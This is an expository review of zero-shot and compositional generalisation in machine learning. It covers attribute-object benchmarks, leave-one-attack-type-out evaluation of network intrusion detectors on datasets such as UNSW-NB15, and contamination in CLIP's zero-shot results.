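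Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that more data of the same kind does little to improve accuracy on unseen combinations. They trained networks from scratch on simple images that vary in two labelled properties, such as colour and shape. With three values per property and only one combination seen for each value, accuracy on unseen combinations was 60 to 80% lower than on seen ones, even with four times as many images. More varied combinations did help, and when training covered more than three quarters of all combinations, accuracy on the rest passed 90% on most of the datasets. These results are somewhat inflated because the team used the test set to pick each network's best training stage.

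By comparison, the training pairs cover 4.5% of the possible combinations in MIT-States and 2% in C-GQA. Many of the missing pairs are impossible, and models for these benchmarks start from pretrained networks, which did better than networks trained from scratch in the same study. Still, such sparse coverage does little to make a model separate attributes from objects. The coverage needed also varies. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026), models trained on artificial scenes with 125,000 possible objects went from below chance to nearly perfect on unseen objects when coverage rose from 30% to 40%.

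Uselis and colleagues explain the success at high coverage by the structure of the features. In networks that generalised well, the features of a combination were close to a sum of one part for each property. If this held exactly for the tomato example, then:

red tomato = red wine − old wine + old tomato

Here each name stands for the average features of photographs of that pair. All three pairs on the right can occur in training, so the classifier can use them to estimate the average features of photographs of red tomatoes. Uselis and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, two seen combinations per value are enough to recognise all the others. Liu and colleagues use similar arithmetic to build a reference for each unseen pair, then adjust it through training.

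### Why an attribute depends on its object

The sum is exact only if changing "old" to "red" has the same effect on wine as on tomatoes, which is rarely true of real attributes. A detector that learned "old" from the rust and dated shapes of cars would rely on the wrong features for an old cheese, which has a dry, cracked rind. Atzmon and colleagues note that white wine is actually yellow, and Misra and colleagues note that a small elephant is much larger than a small snake.

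The same attribute can look different on different objects, which is a separate problem from attributes occurring together in training, such as wheels and metal. More varied photographs of cars would help a detector separate "old" from "rusty", but they would not help it recognise old cheese.

Rao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Transferable Homogeneous Groups for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*, describe a trade-off. A single representation of "old" for all objects carries over to new pairs but loses the details that identify age in a particular object. A separate representation for each pair keeps those details but favours pairs seen in training. They compromise by sharing representations within groups of similar objects, so that old cats and bears help the model recognise an old dog. This works only if training includes a similar enough object with the same attribute, as old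 bread might be for old cheese.

Some attributes are also more abstract than others. *From Model Patterns to Abstract Semantics in Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (2026) argues that many abstract attributes emerge from concrete visual cues, and that models favour the concrete labels. For example, a model might label an old car "rusty" if both words are possible labels, which counts as an error even if the car is rusty.

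### From new pairs to new classes

Recognising a red tomato after seeing only tomatoes of other colours is easier in one respect than recognising a zebra without having seen one, because the classifier has been trained on labelled photographs of tomatoes. Identifying the tomato is therefore ordinary object recognition. A high score on unseen pairs is evidence that the classifier can separate an attribute from the objects it appeared with in training, but not that it can identify an object from a description alone.

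A low score on new combinations is also a warning about wholly new classes, unless wrong labels explain it. If a classifier can't separate "red" from wine even with tomatoes in its training data, then a good score on new animals may come from their resemblance to animals seen in training, as with the renaming trick on ImageNet. The classifier won't necessarily fail on new animals, though, because a description with 85 attributes can leave room for several mistakes, while a single mistake in a two-part pair makes the answer wrong.

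A tester can estimate how much harder a new object is than a new combination by training the same model twice. The first training set leaves out only red tomatoes, and the second leaves out all tomatoes and supplies a description of them instead. If the list of possible answers is the same in both tests, the difference in accuracy on red tomatoes is the accuracy lost by never having seen a tomato.

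## Testing attack detectors on an attack type left out of training

Leaving a class out of training can also test classifiers that were not built for zero-shot learning. A network intrusion detector, for example, is a program that labels each flow, a summary of one exchange between two machines on a network, as benign or as an attack. Attackers keep developing new methods, so a detector will meet types of attack that its training data lacked. In *From zero-shot machine learning to zero-day attack detection*, Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues (2023) used the zero-shot set-up to measure how well detectors cope with such attacks. They did not propose a new detector.

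### Removing one attack type at a time

Their main dataset, UNSW-NB15, dates from 2015 and contains 2,218,761 benign flows and 321,283 attack flows of nine types. Fuzzers, for instance, send a system large amounts of random data to crash it or expose its weaknesses. Generic attacks target encryption, and Reconnaissance attacks gather information about a machine. The test has four steps:

1. Remove every flow of one attack type, such as Fuzzers, from the training data.
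2. Train a classifier to separate benign flows from the eight remaining types of attack.
3. Test it on benign flows, the eight types and the removed type together.
4. Put the type back, remove the next one, and repeat until each type has been absent once.

This is a leave-one-class-out test. For each removed type, the team reports a zero-day detection rate, named after attacks that use a weakness the defenders don't yet know about:

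zero-day detection rate = TP / (TP + FN)

TP is the number of flows of the removed type that the detector labels "attack", and FN is the number it labels "benign". If it labels 201 of 1,000 Fuzzers flows "attack", the rate is 20.1%.

The team tested a random forest, which takes a vote among 50 decision trees, and a neural network with two hidden layers. They deleted network addresses, port numbers and timestamps so that the detectors couldn't learn which machines had launched the attacks. They also ran the test on NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, a second version of the data made from the same captured traffic. It describes each flow with 43 features in NetFlow, a common format for traffic summaries. According to the University of Queensland's *Machine Learning-Based NIDS Datasets*, it has 2,390,275 flows, including 95,053 attacks.

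The table gives the zero-day detection rates in percent.

| Type left out | UNSW-NB15: neural network | UNSW-NB15: random forest | NetFlow version: neural network | NetFlow version: random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 90.3 | 94.4 | 81.5 | 59.3 |
| Fuzzers | 20.1 | 14.8 | 76.2 | 51.3 |
| Generic | 95.9 | 59.1 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Reconnaissance | 91.8 | 89.1 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| DoS (denial of service) | 92.8 | 96.9 | 90.7 | 93.7 |
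| Analysis | 84.4 | 81.4 | 88.5 | 88.0 |
| Backdoor | 99.0 | 99.6 | 97.3 | 99.5 |
| Shellcode | 97.2 | 90.8 | 98.6 | 95.9 |
| Worms | 98.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Average | 85.5 | 80.7 | 92.5 | 87.4 |

Most attack types are easy to detect even when left out of training, but the neural network missed four out of five Fuzzers flows on UNSW-NB15. Its overall accuracy in that run was still 96.9% because most test flows were benign. The published accuracy, detection rate and false alarm rate imply that attacks made up about 7% of the test flows, so labelling every flow benign would have been about 93% accurate.

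The average over types also hides the failure, though less completely. It gives Worms, with 174 flows, the same weight as Generic, with 215,481. Weighting each type by the class counts in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) raises the neural network's average from 85.5% to 89% and lowers the random forest's from 80.7% to 65%, which widens the gap between the two models from about five points to 24.

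As a rough baseline, Sarhan and colleagues cite an experiment with Snort, a tool that compares traffic with rules written for known attacks. Snort detected 17% of 183 attacks for which it had no rule.

### A familiar label for an unfamiliar attack

Sarhan and colleagues test ordinary classifiers, though they describe the test in zero-shot learning terms, as an attribute learning stage followed by an inference stage. The classifiers get no description of the attack type left out of training, and their "attributes" are whatever combinations of features the trees or hidden layers learn to use. There is no class-attribute matrix, so nobody can check a predicted attribute against the true one.

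Another difference is that a zero-shot classifier has to name the unseen class, whereas an attack detector only has to label a Fuzzers flow "attack", and the training data contain many flows with that label. This is like training a classifier to separate animals from vehicles without any zebras, then checking whether it calls a zebra an animal. The test uses no class descriptions, so a bad description can't cause the errors. A low detection rate means that what the detector learned from the other attacks did not carry over to Fuzzers, or that its alarm threshold was too high.

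An earlier experiment came closer to naming new attacks. Rivero, Ribeiro and colleagues (2017), in *A Grassmannian Approach to Zero-Shot Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, used two older datasets that group 22 attack types into four categories, such as denial of service and probing. They removed two types from each category and measured how far each removed type lay from each category and from normal traffic. Seven of the eight types were closest to their own category in both datasets, and the exception had only three records.

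Some margins were tiny, however. In one dataset, a denial-of-service type called teardrop was at a distance of 2.519 from its own category and 2.523 from a category of unauthorised remote access. The method also compares whole groups of records, so someone must already know that the new flows belong together. A detector that judges each flow as it arrives doesn't have this information. And the categories were labels from training, so the method still had no description of a new class.

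*Zero Day Attacks* (2026) objects to the term "zero-day" in such work. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a zero-day attack by its use of an unknown vulnerability, not by what its traffic looks like. An attack through a newly found weakness may produce familiar traffic, while an old technique such as fuzzing can look new to a detector trained without examples of it. A leave-one-class-out test therefore measures how a detector handles unfamiliar behaviour, but it does not estimate the share of real zero-day attacks the detector would catch.

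### Checking the Wasserstein explanation

Sarhan and colleagues explain the misses by how unusual a type's flows are. To measure this, they used the Wasserstein distance, which compares two distributions of a feature, such as the number of bytes sent. If each distribution is a pile of sand spread along a line, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand times how far it moves. For a single feature, it equals:

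W(u, v) = ∫ |U(x) − V(x)| dx

U(x) and V(x) are the shares of flows in each distribution whose value is at most x. For each removed type, the team computed this distance between the training set, which lacked the type, and the test set, which included it, and averaged it over 45 features. Most types had an average of about 0.2. The team concluded that types with a high distance are harder to detect.

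The trouble is that this distance also depends on the size of the removed type. Let R(x) describe the rest of the data, A(x) the removed type, and s the type's share of the data that include it. The data with the type are then a mixture:

F(x) = (1 − s) R(x) + s A(x)

Subtracting this from R(x) leaves s × (R(x) − A(x)), so the distance is:

W(R, F) = s × W(R, A)

The measured distance is the attack type's share of the data times its distance from the rest of the data. A type that lies 0.5 from the rest has a measured distance of 0.30 if it makes up 60% of the data, but only 0.005 if it makes up 1%. Averaging over the features doesn't change this, because the share s is the same for every feature.

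The class counts suggest that class size had a large effect on the results. The table compares these counts with the distances in an earlier version of the study, *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection* (2021).

| Type | Flows in UNSW-NB15 | Share of all attacks | Distance | Caught by the neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 215,481 | 67% | 1.0 | 95.9% |
| Exploits | 44,525 | 14% | 0.5 | 90.3% |
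| Fuzzers | 24,246 | 7.5% | 0.5 | 20.1% |
| DoS | 16,353 | 5.1% | about 0.2 | 92.8% |
| Reconnaissance | 13,987 | 4.4% | about 0.2 | 91.8% |
| Analysis, Backdoor, Shellcode, Worms | 174 to 2,677 each | under 1% each | about 0.2 | 84.4% to 99.0% |

The three largest types have the three highest distances. Generic has the highest, yet the neural network caught nearly all of it. Exploits and Fuzzers have the same distance, but the network caught 90% of one and 20% of the other. The random forest's results fit the explanation a little better, since it caught only 59% of Generic, but it also caught 94% of Exploits.

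In the NetFlow version, which comes from the same traffic, Generic shrinks to 16,560 flows, or 17% of the attacks. Exploits is now the largest type with 33%, followed by Fuzzers with 23%. These types also now have the highest distances, 1.0 for Exploits and 0.9 for Fuzzers. The formula predicts this shift, but the features changed along with the counts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of type size. The size of a type depends on the software that turns packets into flows. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CIC UNSW-NB15 Augmented Dataset*, made with another tool, has only 4,632 Generic flows.

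The formula does not fully explain the distances. Worms make up about 0.05% of the attacks, so their distance should be close to zero, far below 0.2. Some other difference between the training and test data probably adds a similar amount for every type. The distances also seem to be on a different scale from the formula's. The team scaled the features to lie between 0 and 1, so the distance could never exceed the type's share, let alone reach 1.0. The team may have divided all the distances by the largest.

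The published counts also may not match the flows the team used. Attacks make up 12.6% of UNSW-NB15, but the reported rates imply only about 5% in the test that left out Worms, so the team may have discarded repeated records. On the NetFlow version, the rates fit a test set with every flow of the removed type and about 30% of the other flows. Such a test set would increase the removed type's share in the comparison, but larger types would still have larger shares.

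Dividing each distance by the type's share roughly corrects for size. This gives 1.5 for Generic, 3.6 for Exploits and 6.6 for Fuzzers, so Fuzzers may be the most unusual of the three. But it also gives about 370 for Worms, which both models caught almost completely. That figure is so high because dividing by a tiny share also magnifies the unexplained 0.2. It would be better to calculate W(R, A) directly, without mixing the type into the rest.

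Even that would not show where the unusual flows lie. A detector is likely to miss flows that resemble benign traffic more than known attacks, and a single distance from everything else can't show which they resemble more. Measuring the distance to benign flows and the distance to known attacks separately would help. Plots in *UNSW-NB15 Computer Security Dataset* (2021) show many attack records among the normal ones, including some from both Exploits and Fuzzers. But the plots reduce the data to two dimensions and don't explain why the detectors caught one type and missed the other.

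The choice of features also affects detection. The neural network caught 76% of the Fuzzers flows with NetFlow features, up from 20% with the earlier features. Both sets of features summarise the same traffic, so fuzzing is not inherently hard to recognise.

### The same record under several names

A leave-one-class-out test assumes that the training data contain no examples of the removed attack type. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis and Detection against Network Attacks in the Overlapping Phenomenon of Behavior Attribute*, found that this assumption fails in UNSW-NB15. Records with identical feature values have different attack labels, and a sample has 1.689 labels on average. The overlap affects Analysis, Backdoor, DoS, Exploits and Fuzzers in particular.

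Some attack types overlap by definition. An attacker can flood a server with random data to make it unavailable, which is both fuzzing and denial of service (DoS). In other cases, the features leave out whatever distinguishes the two attacks. If the tester removes the DoS type from training, copies of some DoS records remain there under "Exploits", labelled as attacks, so a detector can catch those records at test time by memory alone.

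This may partly explain the high rates for DoS and Backdoor. It fits Campos's finding that a random forest trained to name the attack types in UNSW-NB15 labelled many Analysis, DoS and Shellcode flows "Exploits". The forest's per-class accuracy was 99.3% when separating benign flows from attacks, but 38.2% when naming the attack type. Overlap doesn't guarantee detection, however, since Fuzzers is also on Xie and colleagues' list.

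The remedy is to delete every training record whose features match those of a record in the removed type. A tester could also remove related types together, because a new attack in practice may have no close relative in training, and removing one type at a time rarely tests that case. In *usfAD Based Effective Unknown Attack Detection Focused IDS Framework*, Uddin, Aryal and colleagues (2024) trained a random forest with one type missing, then with every possible pair missing, and so on. On both UNSW-NB15 and an older dataset, NSL-KDD, its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, fell as more types were missing. The forest labelled most of the unseen attacks normal. The test set always contained all types, so the F1 score mixes known and unseen attacks and can't replace a detection rate for each type.

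### Attacks made in a laboratory

The detectors in these tests learned from staged attacks. The University of New South Wales (UNSW) describes its dataset, UNSW-NB15, as a mixture of real normal activity and synthetic attacks. Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, classes the normal traffic as synthetic too in its list of datasets. It gives the recording time as 31 hours, with fewer than 45 machines.

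In staged traffic, attacks can share features that are unrelated to attacking. Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, found that network protocol and time-to-live features separate benign from malicious flows in UNSW-NB15 with 98% accuracy, a difference they attribute to the design of the test network. Time to live is a counter in each packet that limits how many devices may pass it on.

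Leaving out an attack type doesn't expose this shortcut, because the removed type came from the same equipment as the others. A detector that recognises the equipment can catch a "new" attack without having learned anything about attacks. Sarhan and colleagues' list of deleted fields includes neither the protocol nor time to live, so this shortcut may partly explain their high detection rates. The tester could check by deleting these two features and repeating the test, or by taking the unseen attack from another network.

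Campos suspects a similar shortcut in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, another widely used dataset. Detectors there recognised cross-site scripting, an attack that hides malicious code in web pages, although the features don't include the traffic's content, where the code would be. Campos also tested detectors on whole attack campaigns absent from training, because flows from one campaign are nearly alike and a random split puts some in training and some in the test set. On a related dataset, CIC-IDS2017, the best F1 score for separating attacks from benign traffic fell from 0.997 to 0.596. In a corrected version of that dataset it was 0.949, so errors in the original data also contributed to the fall.

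*Expectations Versus Reality* (2024) cites an analysis that found significant differences between the benign flows of three synthetic datasets, including UNSW-NB15, and two recordings from real networks. A detector's false alarm rate on the synthetic flows may therefore be a poor guide to its rate on a real network.

### Thresholds and false alarms

A detector that labelled every flow "attack" would have a zero-day detection rate of 100%, so that rate is meaningful only together with the false alarm rate, the share of benign flows that the detector flags. In Sarhan and colleagues' tests on UNSW-NB15, the false alarm rate was between 0.06% and 0.60%. Even a false alarm rate of 0.5% would produce about 11,000 false alarms in the dataset's 31 hours of traffic, or six a minute.

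The false alarm rate also changed with the type left out. For the neural network, it was 0.15% without Fuzzers and between 0.35% and 0.60% when any other type was left out. For the random forest, it was 0.06% without Fuzzers and at least 0.33% otherwise. The detection rate for Fuzzers may therefore be low partly because the detectors were stricter. Lowering their thresholds to match the false alarm rates of the other runs would catch more Fuzzers flows, though the published figures don't show how many.

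*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) removes this difference by setting every detector's threshold so that it flags 1% of benign flows. Zaro took the corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, deleted duplicate records and any that appear under more than one label, and left six attack families out of training, one at a time. When trained on every family, all four detectors caught at least 99.9% of attacks. The table gives the percentage of each family they caught when it was absent from training, averaged over five runs. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting earlier errors. Two of the detectors are neural networks, one convolutional and one a transformer.

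| Family left out | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS | 98.8 | 97.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| DDoS (denial of service from many machines) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Port scans | 48.1 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Password guessing | 57.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Botnet | 94.0 | 20.6 | 28.5 | 17.6 |
| Web attacks | 58.8 | 8.7 | 16.3 | 6.2 |
| Average | 76.2 | 40.2 | 25.8 | 22.8 |

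These averages are mostly far below those of Sarhan and colleagues, even though a threshold of 1% allows more false alarms than their detectors raised. The attacks, features and models all differ, and any of these differences could be the cause. In the earlier tests the neural network had a higher average than the random forest, but here the random forest was far ahead of both neural networks.

All four detectors caught DDoS when it was left out of training, probably because its flows resemble those of DoS, which was still in training. But when DoS was left out and DDoS was in training, the neural networks caught only about 4% of DoS. An attack type's similarity to the known attacks is therefore not enough to predict whether a detector will catch it.

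The results also varied greatly between runs that used the same families but different random samples of flows. The random forest caught between 81% and 85% of port scans in two runs and between 23% and 26% in the other three. The transformer caught 88% of botnet flows in one run and none in the other four. Sarhan and colleagues report only means over five folds, which could hide similar variation. The botnet and web-attack rows are especially unreliable because each run had only 221 botnet and 32 web-attack test flows.

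A detector can do well on a measure that covers all thresholds and still fail at the one in use. When port scans were left out of training, XGBoost had an area under the ROC curve of 0.949, meaning that it gave a random port scan a higher score than a random benign flow about 95% of the time. But with the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, it caught only 10% of port scans, because the rest scored below the top 1% of benign flows.

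One of several ways Zaro tried to improve detection was to train on benign flows only and flag whatever looks unusual, so that every attack is equally unfamiliar. An isolation forest, which looks for flows that are easy to separate from the rest, caught 10.5% of the attacks on average, and an autoencoder, a network that flags flows it can't reconstruct well, caught 4.6%. Uddin and colleagues favour this approach and report that one such method, usfAD, clearly beat ordinary classifiers on unseen attacks. The approach's success may depend on the method used or on how many false alarms the threshold allows.

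Zaro also trained the tree-based detectors to name the known families and to flag a flow when their confidence that it was benign was low. This raised XGBoost's average to 52.7% but lowered the random forest's to 67.0%. The ordinary detectors did better on the corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018 than on the first dataset, averaging 83.3% for the random forest, 71.0% for XGBoost and 28.5% for the convolutional network. On the corrected dataset, the tree-based models had the most difficulty with port scans and web attacks.

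Zaro reads these results as consistent with those of Sarhan and colleagues, who also found that detectors miss some types almost entirely. Guo's survey, *A review of machine learning-based zero-day attack detection* (2023), likewise found that existing methods perform unevenly across attack types. A single average hides these differences, so testers should report the detection rate for each type, at a fixed false alarm rate and over several runs.

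### Held-out categories in other detectors

The same test works for any detector that groups many kinds of thing under one label. Suppose a filter for harmful text is trained on threats, slurs and scams, and a tester wants to know how it handles a kind of harm that nobody labelled. The tester can get a rough answer by training the filter without scams and measuring the share of scams it still flags. But some scams also contain threats, so the tester would have to remove those messages from the threat category as well. The filter would also need a threshold chosen on harmless messages, ideally ones about money, because otherwise a filter that flags every mention of a bank transfer would appear to generalise well to scams.

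Malware detection has the same problem. In *Z-MDZS*, Buriro, Luccio and colleagues use zero-shot learning to try to detect previously unseen malware from its properties. Xie and colleagues found that samples in CCCS-CIC-AndMal-2020, a collection of Android malware with 14 malicious categories, have 1.413 labels on average. One category, "Zeroday", overlaps with "Trojan", which covers programs that carry out an attacker's instructions on the victim's device. A tester who left out only "Trojan" would still have some of the same samples in training under "Zeroday".

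## Zero-shot tests of models pretrained on web data

A tester who has a detector's whole training set can leave an attack type out of it. Models pretrained on web data learn from millions or billions of images and texts that someone else collected, and the tester can rarely remove any of them. Researchers still report "zero-shot" scores for these models, but they use the term in a different sense.

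### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

In the sense that Palatucci and colleagues introduced in 2009, a test is zero-shot if its classes had no labelled examples in training. In the newer sense, it is zero-shot if the model gets no training examples for the task, whatever it learned before. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues note that computer vision researchers normally use the term for unseen kinds of object, and say that they use it more broadly, for unseen datasets. They took the idea partly from the "zero-data" work of Larochelle and colleagues and partly from research on language models, where GPT-1 and GPT-2 had shown some ability at tasks they were not specifically trained for.

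Both meanings also occur in text classification. Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, wrote them down as two definitions:

- **Restrictive:** the classifier gets labelled texts for some classes and must then choose among these and others of the same kind. For example, it trains on texts about health and business, and the test adds sport and politics.
- **Wild:** the classifier never gets labelled texts for any of the classes in the test.

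The wild definition is stricter about labels because it allows no seen classes to learn from. But it doesn't restrict training on a similar task or on unlabelled text, in which the word "sports" may have appeared thousands of times. Two of Yin and colleagues' models satisfy the definition, but their scores differed with the task they were trained on. One was trained to match 100,000 Wikipedia articles with Wikipedia's categories, and the other only to judge whether one statement follows from another. On ten topics from Yahoo, the Wikipedia model scored 52.1% and the other 45.7%. The Wikipedia model did worse on emotions, with an F1 score of 21.2 against 25.2, and on the needs of people in disasters, with 27.7 against 38.0. Yin and colleagues think it did well on topics because Yahoo's resemble Wikipedia's.

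In *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, Di, Wang and Xie (2026) call a test "zero-shot" if the model gets no task-specific training or changes and the task is specified only by a text prompt. They note that the model may still have seen related examples in earlier training, which the makers of commercial models do not disclose.

### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP, the model that Radford and colleagues built at OpenAI, is the standard example. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that each turn their input into a list of numbers of the same length, called an embedding. They trained together on 400 million images with accompanying text from the web, in batches of 32,768 pairs. For each image in a batch, training adjusts both encoders so that the image's own text fits it better than the other 32,767 do. The penalty for image i is:

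−log [ exp(s · cos(xᵢ, tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(xᵢ, tⱼ)) ]

Here xᵢ is the embedding of the image, tᵢ is the embedding of its own text, and the sum runs over the texts in the batch. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The scale s is learned in training and capped at 100. A second penalty of the same form trains the model to match each text to its own image.

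To classify a photograph, CLIP uses the same comparison with the class names as the texts:

1. Put each class name into a sentence, such as "A photo of a zebra."
2. Compute the embedding of each sentence with the text encoder.
3. Compute the embedding of the photograph with the image encoder.
4. Predict the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph.

Suppose the similarities are 0.28 for zebra, 0.25 for horse and 0.20 for okapi. With a scale of 100, the formula gives zebra a probability of about 95% and horse about 5%. Small differences in similarity can therefore produce a confident answer.

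CLIP still uses a compatibility function, but a sentence embedding replaces the row of the class-attribute matrix. Nobody needs to state that zebras have stripes and hooves, because CLIP learns to connect the word "zebra" with the animal's appearance from photographs of zebras whose captions mention them.

CLIP needs class names that are unambiguous. ImageNet includes both the construction crane and the bird, and the word "crane" alone doesn't distinguish them. Adding context helps, such as "a type of pet" after "boxer". On ImageNet, putting the name in the sentence "A photo of a …" raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the bare name, and averaging the embeddings of 80 sentences added another 3.5. Some datasets, such as one of German traffic signs, were published with numbers instead of class names, and CLIP can't classify their images until someone supplies the names.

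The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, about the same as the original ResNet-50, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training photographs. In 2017, Visual N-Grams had reached 11.5% on the same kind of test.

### Why the classes are no longer new

These 1,000 classes were hardly new to CLIP, because their names were among the search terms used to collect its training data. Radford and colleagues searched for images whose text contained one of 500,000 queries. The queries included every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, the titles of its more popular articles, and every entry in WordNet, the database from which ImageNet takes its classes. The team kept up to 20,000 image-text pairs per query, while ImageNet has about 1,280 labelled training photographs per class. For a common animal, CLIP may therefore have trained on about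 15 times as many photographs as an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

A photograph of a zebra with the caption "a zebra at the zoo" is in effect a labelled example. Radford and colleagues describe each training batch as a small classification dataset with 32,768 classes and one example of each. So zebras are a seen class for CLIP by the older definition.

In one experiment, five people assigned 3,669 photographs to 37 breeds of cat and dog, given only the breed names. They averaged 53.7%, which rose to 75.7% when they were shown one example photograph per breed. CLIP, also given only the names, scored 93.5%. A name like "Japanese Chin" is useful only to someone who has already connected it with the dog. Radford and colleagues conclude that people learn much more than CLIP does from a first example, but CLIP's training data already contained examples.

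"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" compares zero-shot CLIP with a classifier trained on ResNet-50 features of labelled photographs from each dataset. CLIP beat this classifier by more than 20 points on cars and food, but lost by more than 10 on flowers and aircraft. The paper suggests that these uneven results may reflect how much relevant material the web data contained.

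Radford and colleagues checked for contamination only by looking for copies of test images. Across 35 datasets, a median of 2.2% of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training data. Removing the duplicates rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, and the largest change was 0.6 points, on a bird dataset. This is good evidence that CLIP had not simply memorised the answers, but it does not show whether the classes were new, because CLIP could have learned to recognise bluebirds from thousands of other photographs.

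CLIP's results on the bird species of CUB also suggest that the usual split between seen and unseen classes means little for it. In figures collected by Pu and colleagues, CLIP scores 54.8% on the 150 "seen" species and 55.2% on the 50 "unseen" ones. It was not trained specifically on the seen species, so it has no advantage on them.

### Concept frequency and accuracy

If CLIP recognises a class because its training data included captioned photographs of it, it should do better on classes with more such photographs. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues tested this in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), using models whose training data are public. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly class names, from 27 test datasets and counted how often each occurs in five collections of 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs each. A pair counted only if the text contained the concept's words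 and an automatic tagger found the concept in the image. They then compared the counts with the results of 10 CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models.

Accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of matching pairs)

The table gives average accuracy in percent for concepts with different numbers of matching pairs. The names of the collections show their approximate size in millions.

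| Training data and model | 0 pairs | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M, ResNet-50 | 5.1 | 13.9 | 20.2 | 32.9 | 44.3 |
| CC-12M, ViT-B/16 | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| YFCC-15M, ViT-B/16 | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-B/16 | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 | 60.4 | 58.9 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 76.7 |

In the second row, the last three columns rise by about 12.5 points for every tenfold increase in pairs. If the trend continued, a concept with 5,000 pairs would need 50,000 to gain another 12.5 points and 500,000 to gain 25. Udandarao and colleagues conclude that such models need exponentially more data for linear gains, and that the models' results therefore do not count as zero-shot generalisation.

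Common concepts might do better only because the training data contain images very similar to the test images. To test this, the team analysed a model trained on a collection of 200 million images from which the 50 million most similar to ImageNet's validation set had been removed. Accuracy dropped substantially, but the trend remained. The trend also remained in a second experiment, which used models trained on 30 million artificial images with a different mix of concepts.

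A third explanation, that the rare concepts are inherently difficult to recognise, is harder to exclude. They are often aircraft variants and bird species, which have many lookalikes and would be difficult even with plenty of examples. Using several web collections doesn't solve this, because the same concepts are rare in all of them, with correlations between the collections' counts ranging from 0.63 to 0.97. A cleaner test would compare two models on the same concept, one trained on many pictures of it and one on few.

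The column for zero pairs is the closest the study comes to a real zero-shot test. Models trained on the three smaller collections reach only 5% to 21% accuracy there, but those trained on LAION-400M do about as well on concepts with no matching pairs as on those with up to ten. Udandarao and colleagues warn that their count misses some occurrences, so many of the concepts counted as absent probably were in the data. Models may also have recognised some concepts without examples. The red-necked grebe, for instance, has a count of zero, but its name describes it, so a model that can recognise grebes and red necks could identify the bird.

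The team also built a test set, Let It Wag!, from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. All 40 CLIP models they tested scored lower on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. Among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap shrank as models improved.

Later results from Uselis and colleagues on new combinations suggest that the variety of the examples matters as well as their number. In another later study, Di and colleagues tested how well image generators mark a named object in a picture. In manga drawings, the average overlap between the marked area and the correct one was 55.4% for Nano Banana 2, a generator from Google, and 18.0% for the best specialist system. In paintings, the figures were 82.5% and 75.5%. Training data with marked objects in manga must be very scarce, so Di and colleagues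 consider these results harder to explain by leakage. However, the objects were familiar, and only the combination of task and drawing style was unusual.

### What the attribute benchmarks now test

Papers that still use AwA2, CUB and SUN keep the old form of the test, but the pretrained networks they start from may already have been trained on the test's unseen classes. The clean split of Xian and colleagues prevents this overlap only for feature extractors trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

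| Method | Pretrained parts | Earlier contact with the ten unseen animals of AwA2 |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroDiff++ (2026) | ResNet-101, trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes | None in pretraining |
| AAVS (2026) | ViT trained with DINOv2 | Probably photographs, without names |
| CAST (2026) | Image classifiers from PyTorch's library, and CLIP's text encoder | Probably none for the classifiers. The text encoder learned the names together with photographs |

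The ten animals include giraffes, walruses and blue whales. DINOv2, the training method behind AAVS's features, learns from unlabelled images, so it can't have connected a giraffe with the word. But if the images included giraffes, as is likely in a large collection, the network has already learned features that suit them, which is the advantage the clean split was meant to remove. For other methods, the name "ViT" isn't enough to tell whether the network was pretrained on the test animals, because some vision transformers are pretrained on the 1,000 classes and others on ImageNet's full list of about 21,000, which includes giraffes and walruses.

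Heyden and colleagues fit CAST without photographs, but its text encoder had already learned during CLIP's training to place the sentence about giraffes where the image encoder placed photographs of giraffes. Its embedding of the word "giraffe" therefore contains information about the animal's appearance that would otherwise have had to come from a table of attributes.

CAST reached about 70% on AwA2's unseen animals with CLIP's text encoder, and about 11 points less with a small encoder trained on the dataset's own attributes. This gap gives a rough idea of how much contamination helps, though part of it may come from CLIP's richer descriptions. For giraffes, rats and walruses, CAST matched or beat a classifier built from labelled photographs of those animals.

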